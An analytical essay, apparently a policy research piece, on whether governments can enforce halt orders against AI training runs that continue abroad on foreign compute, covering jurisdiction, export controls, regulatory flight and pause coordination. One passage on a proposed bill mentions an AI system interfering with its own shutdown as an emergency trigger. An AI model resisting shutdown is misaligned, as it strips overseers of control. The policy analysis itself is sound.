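# Government Reach over AI Projects That Cross Borders or Move Their Computing Abroad

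## What a halt order would have to reach

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training or running an AI model. Within its own territory, a government can enforce such an order with inspectors, police and courts. Elsewhere, it has to rely on its authority over its own companies and citizens, its hold on the supply of chips or money, or the cooperation of whichever government controls the territory. AI developers own buildings, rent machines and employ people in many countries, so a national plan to stop a dangerous project is likely to run into this limit.

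Writers disagree about how far a halt order can reach. Some think a home government can control its developers almost wherever they go. Others expect some projects to escape control by a single government, and a third group considers long-distance control unlawful or self-defeating. No government is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run and then pursued it abroad, so all sides argue from law, related orders, the location of hardware and what happened in other industries.

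### A worked case

Suppose the US government orders an American frontier developer (a company training models at or near the highest capability of the day) to halt a training run partway through. Most of the company's machines are in the United States, but it also has a subsidiary in Malaysia with its own cluster of AI chips, rents capacity from a cloud provider in Europe, and employs researchers in London. Copies of the unfinished model are stored on servers in several of these places. US officials can make sure the American machines stop, but they cannot shut down the Malaysian cluster by sending officers to the site.

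The United States is the home state, where the developer is incorporated and has its headquarters. Malaysia, Britain and the European country with the rented machines are host states, where the data centres, staff or subsidiary are. Both kinds of state can have a legal claim on the same building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, explains that a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Malaysia has the territorial claim here. The American claim is less direct, because the subsidiary may well be a Malaysian company with an American parent. The paper also distinguishes a legal claim from control. A government's ability to restrict the use of a foreign machine depends on its enforcement power, the company's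 cooperation and agreements between states.

### What a training run needs

Training is a very long calculation in which chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its output gradually improves. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the model's design together are the entire working model. Anyone who has both and enough chips can therefore run it. Because developers save the weights at intervals, a run stopped by a halt order keeps its progress up to the last saved copy and can resume from there, on other machines if those are suitable.

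Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list the technical inputs to AI as data, algorithms and compute, all of which require skilled people. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists what an American developer would have to take along to be free of US government leverage: chips, employees, money and intellectual property. Together, the two lists cover four things: chips and the power to run them, weights and data (with the code that goes with them), people, and money.

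Chips are the hardest part of an AI project to move. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a single machine with 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Redwood Research estimates that a frontier company moving abroad would have to take millions of chips. Unlike a file, which can be copied, a chip's capacity cannot be used by two users at the same time. Whoever possesses a chip can shut everyone else out, most crudely by disconnecting the power or the network.

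Weights, data and code are files. Copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so files are hard to recover once copied. Sastry and colleagues point to the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. The parallel is loose, since companies guard their best weights far more closely than scientists guard a mathematical idea. In the worked case, though, copies had left the country before the order arrived.

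Staff could fly abroad, but hundreds or thousands of them could not do so discreetly, and some would refuse to go. Others would remain subject to home-state law through their citizenship. The London researchers are already abroad. Their knowledge alone would probably not be enough to continue the project, since Redwood Research doubts that the company could compete using only what individuals remember if it had to leave its intellectual property behind.

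A project that has chips and weights still has to pay for salaries and electricity. Money normally moves faster than a project's other resources, but once a government objects, it moves only where banks allow. Redwood Research observes that essentially every major global bank wants to do business in the United States.

Model weights are the easiest input to move abroad and a large computing cluster is the hardest, but no one can continue a frontier training run with the weights alone. The Malaysian cluster therefore matters more to the case than the London office does, and a developer that already has substantial computing capacity abroad is in a very different position from one that would have to build it after the order.

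### Four ways to continue abroad

The simplest way for the company to continue is to use a data centre it already owns in another country. Engineers restart the run in Malaysia from a saved copy, more slowly if the cluster there is smaller. The parent company, its directors, its bank accounts and most of its staff are still in the United States, where courts can punish disobedience. The US government lacks only physical access to the machines, so its order depends on the parent obeying it and the managers in Malaysia obeying the parent.

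A developer that rents foreign cloud capacity relies on a provider that can end the rental. How directly the US government can reach that provider depends largely on the provider's nationality. Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operated 18% of the projects in their survey but 48% by investment value, so a developer that rents a large foreign cluster may well be renting from an American company, which the US government can also give orders to. These figures are rough because they rest on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. If the provider is European, US leverage is less direct. It comes from the developer's own obligations, the route the payments take, and whatever the provider needs from the United States, such as its next batch of chips.

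A developer that transfers its weights can stop as ordered while the recipient, which might be a foreign partner, a foreign government or a new firm, continues the project. Home-state law would then reach the sender but perhaps not the project. US prosecutors could charge the people responsible, but a conviction would not recover the weights. Redwood Research thinks a company that took its weights abroad would probably be detected, since a highly capable model with no extensive training run behind it would look suspicious. That seems right if the new owner puts the model on sale, but it is less convincing if the new owner keeps it for internal use. In either case, the recipient would have to obtain chips under its own name.

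The last option is to move the company itself, including its incorporation, headquarters, staff, money and eventually hardware. This is the slowest and most public of the four moves, and the only one intended to change the company's home state. Even then, the company would still have many ties to the United States, including American citizens on its staff, American investors, and a chip supply that relies on US equipment and software. Redwood Research concludes that the US executive branch could easily block such a departure. It also thinks that a company that abandoned its American assets and left anyway would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

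That conclusion is about a whole company trying to become independent, and it does not settle whether the same company could finish one run on machines it already has in Malaysia, which is a much smaller undertaking. A developer might also do both, restarting in Malaysia while it looks for a new home, and its ties to the United States would then end one at a time.

### Stopping a run and withdrawing a model

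Governments have so far ordered developers to withdraw models from users, not to stop training them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals, and the company shut both off for every customer (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order did not require Anthropic to stop training. Because Anthropic complied, the episode is little evidence of what would happen with a developer that refused. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto US licensing system for AI models, which also applies at the point of release and was run under a framework that the administration had not published.

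Most of the pending legislation has the same focus. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious federal bills as of early December that would give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would include what Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as emergency authority "to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That phrase could cover either kind of order.

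A separate bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is more specific, but its wording fits a training run badly. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), end user access, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down. Elsewhere the bill mentions throttling a system's compute, but it never mentions training. The Secretary could issue an order only after an actual incident, such as a system causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or interfering with its own shutdown. The bill would cover only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model still in training has no customers and no revenue, so a developer could argue that the bill does not cover it, although the Secretary could change the definitions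 by rule. Defying an order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the weights, which is useful to investigators but means the model would still exist as a file.

California has come closer to a power to halt AI projects. In November 2026 its Governor announced recommendations for an emergency shutdown power and a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A cap on development would apply to work inside the laboratory. These recommendations are not law, and California has no export controls or sanctions of its own to use abroad.

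Orders to stop a training run and orders to withdraw a finished model also present different problems when the project is abroad. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a public model is still available, and a developer that wants paying customers has to stay visible to them. A training run has no customers, and the people who know about it are the developer's staff and perhaps the operator of the data centre. Outsiders may find the building on satellite images, but Sastry and colleagues point out that this does not identify the models inside. Training also ties up a great many chips, while a single copy of a finished model needed perhaps a few dozen in 2024. A government would therefore have more trouble confirming that a foreign training run had stopped than that a public model had been withdrawn, but a developer would have more trouble starting a new training run elsewhere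 than setting up another copy of a finished model.

### What counts as escape

People who disagree about whether a project could escape a halt order are sometimes using different standards. The lowest standard is continuing at all, which the Malaysian cluster meets on the day it restarts. Redwood Research uses a much higher one, staying at the frontier, which requires new chips, investors and staff for years. An intermediate standard is running long enough to produce the model that worried the government. A project that runs for six months before failing for lack of money and spare parts may already have done that.

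How much six months matters depends on the pace of the field. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives doubling times for AI capabilities of seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. At those rates, capabilities would slightly less than double in six months in software development and slightly more than double in cybersecurity. The pace could also increase. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 claiming that these companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. The signatories are in a good position to know, but they are self-selected and their claim is a forecast. If they are right, continuing a project abroad for even a short time could produce a model that speeds up work on its successors, and a sanction that takes a year to take effect would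 come too late.

Escape is best defined as continuing a project abroad on a large enough scale, and for long enough, to produce what the government issued the order to prevent. If officials feared this one model, the developer in the worked case would escape by finishing the run. If they wanted to keep the company from building more powerful models for the next five years, a few months in Malaysia would not amount to escape unless the resulting model removed the need for the remaining years of work.

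Whether the developer gets that far depends on the answers to several questions:

- Does international law allow the United States to give orders about machines in Malaysia, and do its existing statutes cover training as well as the export of chips and models?
- What could it do to the parent company, its executives and its banks that would hurt them more than stopping?
- Who operates the foreign data centres, and would they cut off a customer because Washington asked?
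- How long would the run take to restart abroad, compared with the time officials need to notice and act?
- Would the host governments enforce the order, ignore it, or forbid companies on their soil to comply?

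## The view that a home government can hold its developers

Redwood Research makes the fullest case that a frontier developer could not leave the United States against the government's will. The question became topical in late February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. According to DW's *AI* (2026), the company had refused to drop contract terms ruling out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Redwood Research thinks strict regulation, including rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, could also make a company want to leave, so its argument covers a developer facing a halt order.

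On this view, a departing company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it to stay at the frontier. It cannot move them unnoticed, and the president can block the transfers under existing law. Officials would also want to use their powers.

### Moving the assets, or leaving without them

The argument is strongest on chips. Smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions out of data centres that officials can easily watch. American cloud providers, banks, shipping firms and advisers would risk prosecution if they helped, so Redwood Research expects the company to have to do nearly all the work itself. Redwood compares such a departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

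This view relies on export controls for the chips and emergency economic powers for money, property and model weights. Neither requires a vote in Congress, and people who defied them could go to prison.

Redwood Research concedes that individuals could probably still leave with their own money. If the directors did that and started again abroad, they would need compute, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The article's author found no good estimates of where every frontier company's compute is, so this premise is less certain than it sounds. New chips would also be hard to get, because Washington could threaten the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software.

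Leicht separately reached the same conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026) and gave figures to support it. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single 2.2-gigawatt campus. The EU's entire public supercomputing programme had roughly 57,000 AI chips, and Leicht expected its planned "gigafactories", much larger computing centres, no earlier than 2028. Chips differ in power, so the counts are not an exact comparison of capacity, but they are good evidence that European governments could not have hosted Anthropic that year. They are weaker evidence that nobody could, because they leave out private data centres in Europe and everything outside Europe.

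A company's finances can also make it hard to move. Leicht notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a move would have meant restarting that process on a smaller exchange. Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, told DW that Anthropic's main investors included Amazon and Google and that a move might endanger its contracts and liquidity. One reader of the Redwood Research article thought investment alone was reason enough to stay in the US, citing $340 billion of US venture capital in 2025 against $58 billion in Europe.

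### Whether officials would want to act

Redwood Research bases its claim about political will on the government's general attitude to AI. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The government has bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, Congress has restricted chip sales abroad with votes from both parties, and a majority of the public supports measures against exporting powerful models. Washington has also pressured allies, for example to enforce chip restrictions against China. The Biden administration required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government has since rescinded that rule.

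None of this concerns a company trying to leave, and most of it concerns a government that wants American AI to win. An administration that orders its own leading developer to halt has accepted losing some of that lead, and the officials who most want dominance may have opposed the order. Still, a government that stopped a run as too dangerous would probably also object to it continuing in Malaysia. Its will to pursue the project would probably come from fear of the model, and would depend on how many officials shared that fear.

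Redwood Research also argues that keeping a company in the country is much easier than taking it into state ownership. The president cannot seize private property without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired, but the president can block a departure just by forbidding transactions. The government may therefore be able to use export controls to keep developers in the United States some time before it could take one over. It could still lack clear authority to halt a training run at a company it had kept in the country, which is roughly the gap that the pending federal bills leave open.

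### Threats to leave

Redwood Research concludes that a threat to leave should win a company very little if Washington can block the departure and both sides know it. It also notes that AI companies have made such threats before.

In the best-known case, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in May 2023 that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The Decoder (2023) thought OpenAI had never intended to hand Google a market of more than 500 million customers. The case supports Redwood Research's conclusion but not its reasoning. The threat was weak because carrying it out would have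 hurt OpenAI more than the EU, which was not OpenAI's home and did not need to block anything.

By September 2025, OpenAI's leaders had reportedly discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's conversion to a for-profit, although a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans (The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). The company and the state reached an agreement on the restructuring the next month (California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). It is hard to tell whether the talk of leaving affected the terms. California has no export controls it could use to keep a company from leaving, so the threat was at least more credible there than it would be against the federal government.

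The best evidence that a company can win concessions by talking about relocating is a Dutch case from outside AI development. In March 2024 the Dutch authorities announced €2.51 billion for education, knowledge and infrastructure around Eindhoven, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to invest €2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (2024). The aim, according to Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML* (2024), was to stop ASML, the largest supplier of chipmaking equipment, from moving operations abroad. ASML welcomed the money and said it was still deciding where to grow. Even if a government can stop a company from moving its existing operations, it cannot easily make the company build its next factory at home. An AI developer could make the same credible threat about its next data centre. The threat would carry less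 weight against a halt order, because a government that has decided a model is dangerous has already put that danger ahead of the investment.

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic publicly stressed its loyalty to the United States rather than threatening to leave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS that "we are patriotic Americans" (Fortune (2026)). Leicht argued that foreign offers would give the company no leverage, because the administration knew it could not leave, and would force it to decline conspicuously to avoid retaliation. Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, still proposed a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, though he admitted to DW that the plan would probably not work. Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* described British proposals for a bigger office and a dual stock listing. Neither approach kept the Commerce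 Department from restricting two of Anthropic's models in June. Austria then asked the EU to explore hosting the company, in a letter that did not specify how (The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026)).

### Objections and replies

Readers of the Redwood Research article raised several objections, and its author answered some of them. One reader asked how the argument fits with a government that lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January 2026 that President Trump had approved sales of the H200 chip in return for 25% of the revenue. The author accepted this as evidence, though weak, that the administration is more permissive than the article assumed. Chip sales keep profits and jobs in the United States, and their defenders can argue that they make other countries rely on American companies. Washington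 can also cut off later sales if it changes its mind, but it would have much more trouble bringing back a company that had left. This last difference is the convincing one. The 25% cut suggests that this administration will trade control for money, and a departing company could offer money too.

Another reader doubted that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, since export controls did not appear to cover model weights. The June order against Anthropic has weakened this objection, because the order was based on export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of those controls.

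The same reader suggested that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep using American data centres. That might satisfy a company that disliked US taxes or politics, but it would not help one under a halt order, because the machines would still be in the US, where officials could shut them down. Leicht also expects that Washington could cut off a newly foreign company's access to American compute.

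Staff are harder for a government to hold. A reader pointed out that foreign companies such as Mistral, the French AI developer, already hire staff from American ones without objection from the US government. The author agreed that staff can probably leave, but not with the intellectual property, the money or enough chips, and thought the government would respond to a mass exodus even though it has not responded to a small number of departures.

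The most serious objection, raised by a reader, is that over two years or more the location of today's hardware matters much less than where companies install the next generation. Redwood Research expects a backlash even against a gradual move. Leicht disagrees, and thinks allied democracies could come to host a sizeable minority of American developers' compute if they reassured Washington and did not present it as taking the companies away. Leicht's route seems more plausible than open defection, and it matters more for a halt order because American developers would already have data centres abroad, built with US approval, that they could use if a later administration ordered a run to stop.

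### Short projects, foreign hardware and a divided government

Redwood Research's case is about staying at the frontier, but a developer that only wants to finish one training run does not need to be competitive in five years. Losing investors, banks and replacement chips would hurt the developer over months or years, and a run with four months to go could finish before most of the harm is felt. But the threat of prison gives directors and engineers who live in the United States, or hope to return, a reason to obey on the first day.

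Redwood Research's exception for a company already extremely far ahead matters a great deal for halt orders, because the project that most alarms a government may well be the leading one.

With a cluster and saved weights already in Malaysia, the developer in the worked case exports no chips and moves no staff, so officials and journalists have much less to notice. Redwood Research argues that the emergency powers would apply even to a company that moved no chips, because it could hardly avoid transactions with foreign entities. That would give the US government grounds to prosecute people and freeze funds. Those measures would not switch off the machines, and freezing the parent company's money would affect the Malaysian cluster only as its bills came due.

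A divided government can still act quickly. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that in about a month in spring 2026, Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of new AI models, issued a slimmer one that ruled out mandatory licensing, and then placed Anthropic's two models under export controls. Anthropic disabled them late the same day, a Friday (Fortune (2026)). The administration thus got its way within a day despite having no settled policy, but Anthropic chose to comply. A developer determined to resist might instead stall and wait for the policy to change again.

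Some of the government's tools work against keeping a project at home. The June order also barred Anthropic's non-citizen employees from the two models. Taking away a researcher's visa punishes the company, but it also sends the researcher abroad. In October, the company warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). The government had approved 219 Anthropic beneficiaries for H-1B visas, which are for specialised foreign workers, since fiscal year 2021.

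### What would refute the view

A frontier developer that openly left its home country and was still competitive two years later would most clearly refute this view. No developer has publicly tried this. The view would also be doubtful if a developer had a large share of its training compute abroad, with operators that did not depend on American chips or customers. If such a developer could restart a training run before officials could notice and respond, the view would be wrong about short projects.

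The claim that a departed company could not rebuild would fail if someone made competitive AI chips in quantity without American equipment or software. A host state could also finance the company after US banks had dropped it. A court could remove the legal premise by ruling that export controls and emergency powers do not cover an American company's own departure. The claim about political will would be false if an administration knew of a planned departure and let it happen, whether for money or out of indifference.

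## The view that control by one government leaks

Redwood Research asks whether a company could leave its home country. People who think control by one government leaks are concerned that the work could continue elsewhere even if the company stays. If one country forbids a certain kind of AI development, they expect someone to continue it in another, with or without the original company.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described part of this problem as regulatory flight, in which companies move an activity to a country with lighter rules. For example, cloud customers may prefer the provider least able to monitor them.

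*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern. It proposes that cloud providers verify who their largest AI customers are, record how much compute they use, and cut off those who break the rules. If one country required this alone, even one with as much of the cloud market as the United States, providers and customers would have a reason to go elsewhere. That country would then lose sight of the projects that left, and the riskiest ones would end up where oversight is weakest. Cloud customers can move fairly easily, because the large providers already have data centres in many countries and customers use them over a network. Some governments might even try to attract these customers, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

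The argument is stronger for a halt order than for record-keeping. Complying with a reporting rule takes a developer some time and money, but an order to stop ends the whole run, so the developer has much more to gain by moving. Moving should also get easier with time. Sastry and colleagues note that developers need less compute each year for a given level of performance, so a run that only a few sites could host today might fit at many more in a few years. They still expect the most capable models to come from a small number of developers. For this reason, they suggest that governments may be able to use compute to influence when a capability spreads, but not whether it does.

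Both papers left open how much flight stricter rules would cause. Heim and colleagues called for research on the "elasticity" of the compute and AI markets, meaning how strongly companies and customers would respond to such rules. Surveys are poor evidence of this, and actual moves in other industries are better. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a survey by the British startup group Tech Nation in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But founders who consider a move may not make one, and Tech Nation stressed shortages of talent and capital in its evidence, not safety rules. A frontier training run is also harder to move than an ordinary cloud workload because, as Heim and colleagues note, few providers have enough compute for one.

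### Flight and displacement

Control can leak in two ways that people often confuse. One is flight, where the project under order moves abroad, as when the developer in the worked case restarts its run in Malaysia. The other is displacement, where the project under order stops and a rival abroad takes its place, using its own chips, staff and weights. For example, a Chinese developer that had been a few months behind could become the leader without anyone leaving the United States.

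The difference matters because a government needs people or assets it can put pressure on. A developer that flees usually leaves some behind in the United States, but a rival in China may have none there. US courts would then have no defendant, and punishing the American developer would be pointless because it obeyed. Officials could fully enforce a halt order and still see someone else build the model that worried them.

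Governments can try to slow a rival by restricting what it buys. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote access to data centres elsewhere. These measures would slow Chinese developers whether or not the United States halted its own.

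Sastry and colleagues warn that chip restrictions give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, though they think this would be extremely hard. If China succeeded, the US government would lose much of its influence over Chinese developers. The restrictions may also make the Chinese government less willing to agree to a joint halt, as its hostile reaction to Amodei's plan suggests.

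Some cases fall in between. If a company obeys a halt order, its researchers may take jobs with a foreign rival and its customers may start paying that rival. The project has not moved abroad, but the rival can now progress faster. The home government still has some power over the researchers, but very little over customers abroad.

### Lighter rules or joint rules

Some companies and officials conclude from this that a country should not restrict its own developers. Abiri quotes OpenAI telling a British consultation on copyright that AI investment "will flow to jurisdictions with regulatory environments that encourage AI development". That is a claim about flight, but most of the American statements Abiri collects are about displacement, which could happen without any American developer moving. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation",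 without European-style regulation, and Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Anthropic did warn in 2025 that developers might have to "relocate overseas", but because of energy shortages, not regulation.

The argument was still shaping US policy in September 2026. That month, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that the president rejected calls for a slowdown and favoured minimal regulation to keep the United States ahead of China.

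Others start from the same premise and conclude that restrictions must be international. Heim and colleagues wrote that "some form of international agreement will be needed" for oversight of compute to last. They suggested that a country's access to advanced chips could depend on whether it joins the scheme.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's version of this argument. Getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to coordinate. Lifland thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible without waiting for China, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without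 losing.

Amodei agrees in part with each side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, but also that not building AI might simply put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and Lifland quotes it as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

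A week later Amodei was open to a pause, but only a global one that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but said "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable. As head of Anthropic, Amodei has an obvious interest in the company not being stopped alone, although that does not make the argument wrong.

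The harm from displacement depends on what the government fears. If it fears that the model will escape human control whoever trains it, and a rival trains it nine months later than the halted project would have, the halt has delayed the danger by nine months. If it mainly fears a rival government having the model first, the same halt has made things worse.

### Whether lighter rules buy a lasting lead

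Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the conclusion that countries should hold back from regulating, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of unregulated development produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index on whether a lead can last. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and almost twelve times as much private investment. These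 figures are old for a fast-moving field, and some of the narrowing on MMLU may just reflect that the best models were nearing the maximum score. They are still decent evidence that a lead can shrink quickly, even with a large advantage in resources.

Abiri points out that China regulates its developers too. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. Good rules can save time. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, and the products reached the market 40% faster than through the standard process. Abiri concedes that bad rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

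This is a good reply to the claim that all regulation drives companies away, but it applies much less to a halt order. The firms in Abiri's examples could meet the rules and keep operating, whereas a developer under a halt order can comply only by stopping.

Abiri argues that rivals soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities, so a country that drops its safeguards accepts lasting risks for a short-lived advantage. He allows that this might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence, but he thinks racing without safeguards undermines security.

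The evidence on shrinking leads also counts against a unilateral halt. If Chinese developers can catch up within months, deregulation does not give the United States a lasting lead, and stopping American developers delays a dangerous model only briefly. Abiri's case against deregulation therefore fits best with the view that restrictions have to be international.

### How much flight a halt could survive

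A simple example with invented numbers shows how flight and displacement combine. Suppose the government orders an American project to halt for two years. If the project obeys, it resumes when the halt ends. If it flees, it loses three months and then continues abroad at its old speed. A foreign rival, whose pace does not depend on the halt, is on course to build an equally capable model nine months after the American project would originally have finished.

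If the project obeys the halt, the rival builds the model first, after a delay of nine months. If the project flees, the delay is three months. If the probability of flight is *p*, the average delay is 3*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − 6*p*, months. The table gives the same calculation for rivals that are closer or further behind.

| Chance that the project flees | Average delay, rival 2 months behind | Average delay, rival 9 months behind | Average delay, rival 2 years behind |
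|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 2 months | 7.5 months | 18.75 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 6 months | 13.5 months |
| 100% | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months |

If the rival is nine months behind, a government that wants an average delay of at least six months can accept at most a 50% chance that the project will flee. A government that would settle for three months gets that delay even if the project is certain to flee. One that needs a year cannot get it even if the project stays, because the rival finishes first. If the rival is only two months behind, the chance of flight makes no difference to the delay.

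The three months matter as much as the rate. A developer that already has a large cluster and saved weights abroad might lose only a few weeks by moving. If it were also nearly certain to move, there would be almost no delay.

The tolerable rate of fleeing is much lower when the order covers several developers and one dangerous model is enough to cause the harm. If five equally advanced developers each have an independent 10% chance of fleeing, the chance that at least one flees is 41%, and the average delay is about six and a half months. At 25% each, the average delay falls to about four and a half months. To keep it at six months, the government would have to keep each developer's chance of fleeing to about 13%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one successful escape would encourage the others and a harsh punishment would deter them.

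The rival's pace could also change. Abiri cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. If so, a rival that had been following American developers would slow down once it had no one to follow, and the halt would gain more than nine months. Researchers who left the halted company for the rival would speed up the rival's work and reduce the time gained.

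Governments also care about more than delay. Heim and colleagues warn that high-risk projects could move to places with less scrutiny. If this project moved, the model could arrive three months late and with weaker safeguards than it would have had at home. Officials who thought a move would probably weaken the safeguards might prefer to keep the project running under supervision, even if the chance of its moving were only one in ten.

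## The view that long-distance control is unlawful or self-defeating

Some governments and scholars think Washington should not try to stop the Malaysian cluster even if it could. Their legal argument is that only Malaysia may decide what runs on its soil. Their strategic argument is that using control over chips, cloud services or models in this way gives other countries a reason to build their own. Either argument can be right without the other. For example, a lawful order could still persuade Malaysia to buy from suppliers outside the United States.

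### The host state's authority

Suppose Malaysian officials approved the data centre, connected it to the grid and see no danger in the training run. An American order against the run would overrule them, and the people who issued it would not be accountable to Malaysian voters. Malaysia would be defending what Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, call Westphalian sovereignty, the exclusion of outsiders from authority within a territory. On this view, addressing the order to the American parent company would not help much, since the parent would only be passing on a foreign government's command.

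The Chinese government has made this argument for years. Yew and colleagues trace the idea of "Internet sovereignty", that a country should govern the internet within its borders, to a Chinese white paper of 2010. In 2023 China's foreign ministry published a long attack on American "long-arm jurisdiction", its name for the US government's use of domestic law against foreign people and companies. Malaysia could make the same argument more credibly, because China has not kept to the principle itself. In October 2025 China announced that some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence, though it suspended the rule a month later.

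European officials have mostly made a narrower complaint. After the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The spokesperson seems to accept that a government may take emergency measures with effects abroad, as long as they do not single out its allies.

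The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats the order as part of a longer series. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

The legal objection is stronger against an order to switch off machines in Malaysia, which controls what happens on Malaysian territory, than against a refusal to sell Malaysia more chips, since the chips are American goods and countries have no general duty to export. The June order was closer to a refusal to sell because it limited whom an American company could serve. The absolute version of the objection, that only the host state may regulate, also leaves out the home state's claim over its own companies.

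*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run the infrastructure. Malaysia could have every right to let the cluster run and still be unable to finish the training run if it depended on American companies for spare parts and software. The strategic argument is about how long other countries would tolerate that dependence.

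### How using leverage could erode it

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Global networks for payments and data tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Farrell and Newman also expected governments that feared being cut off to look for ways to leave the network or reshape it.

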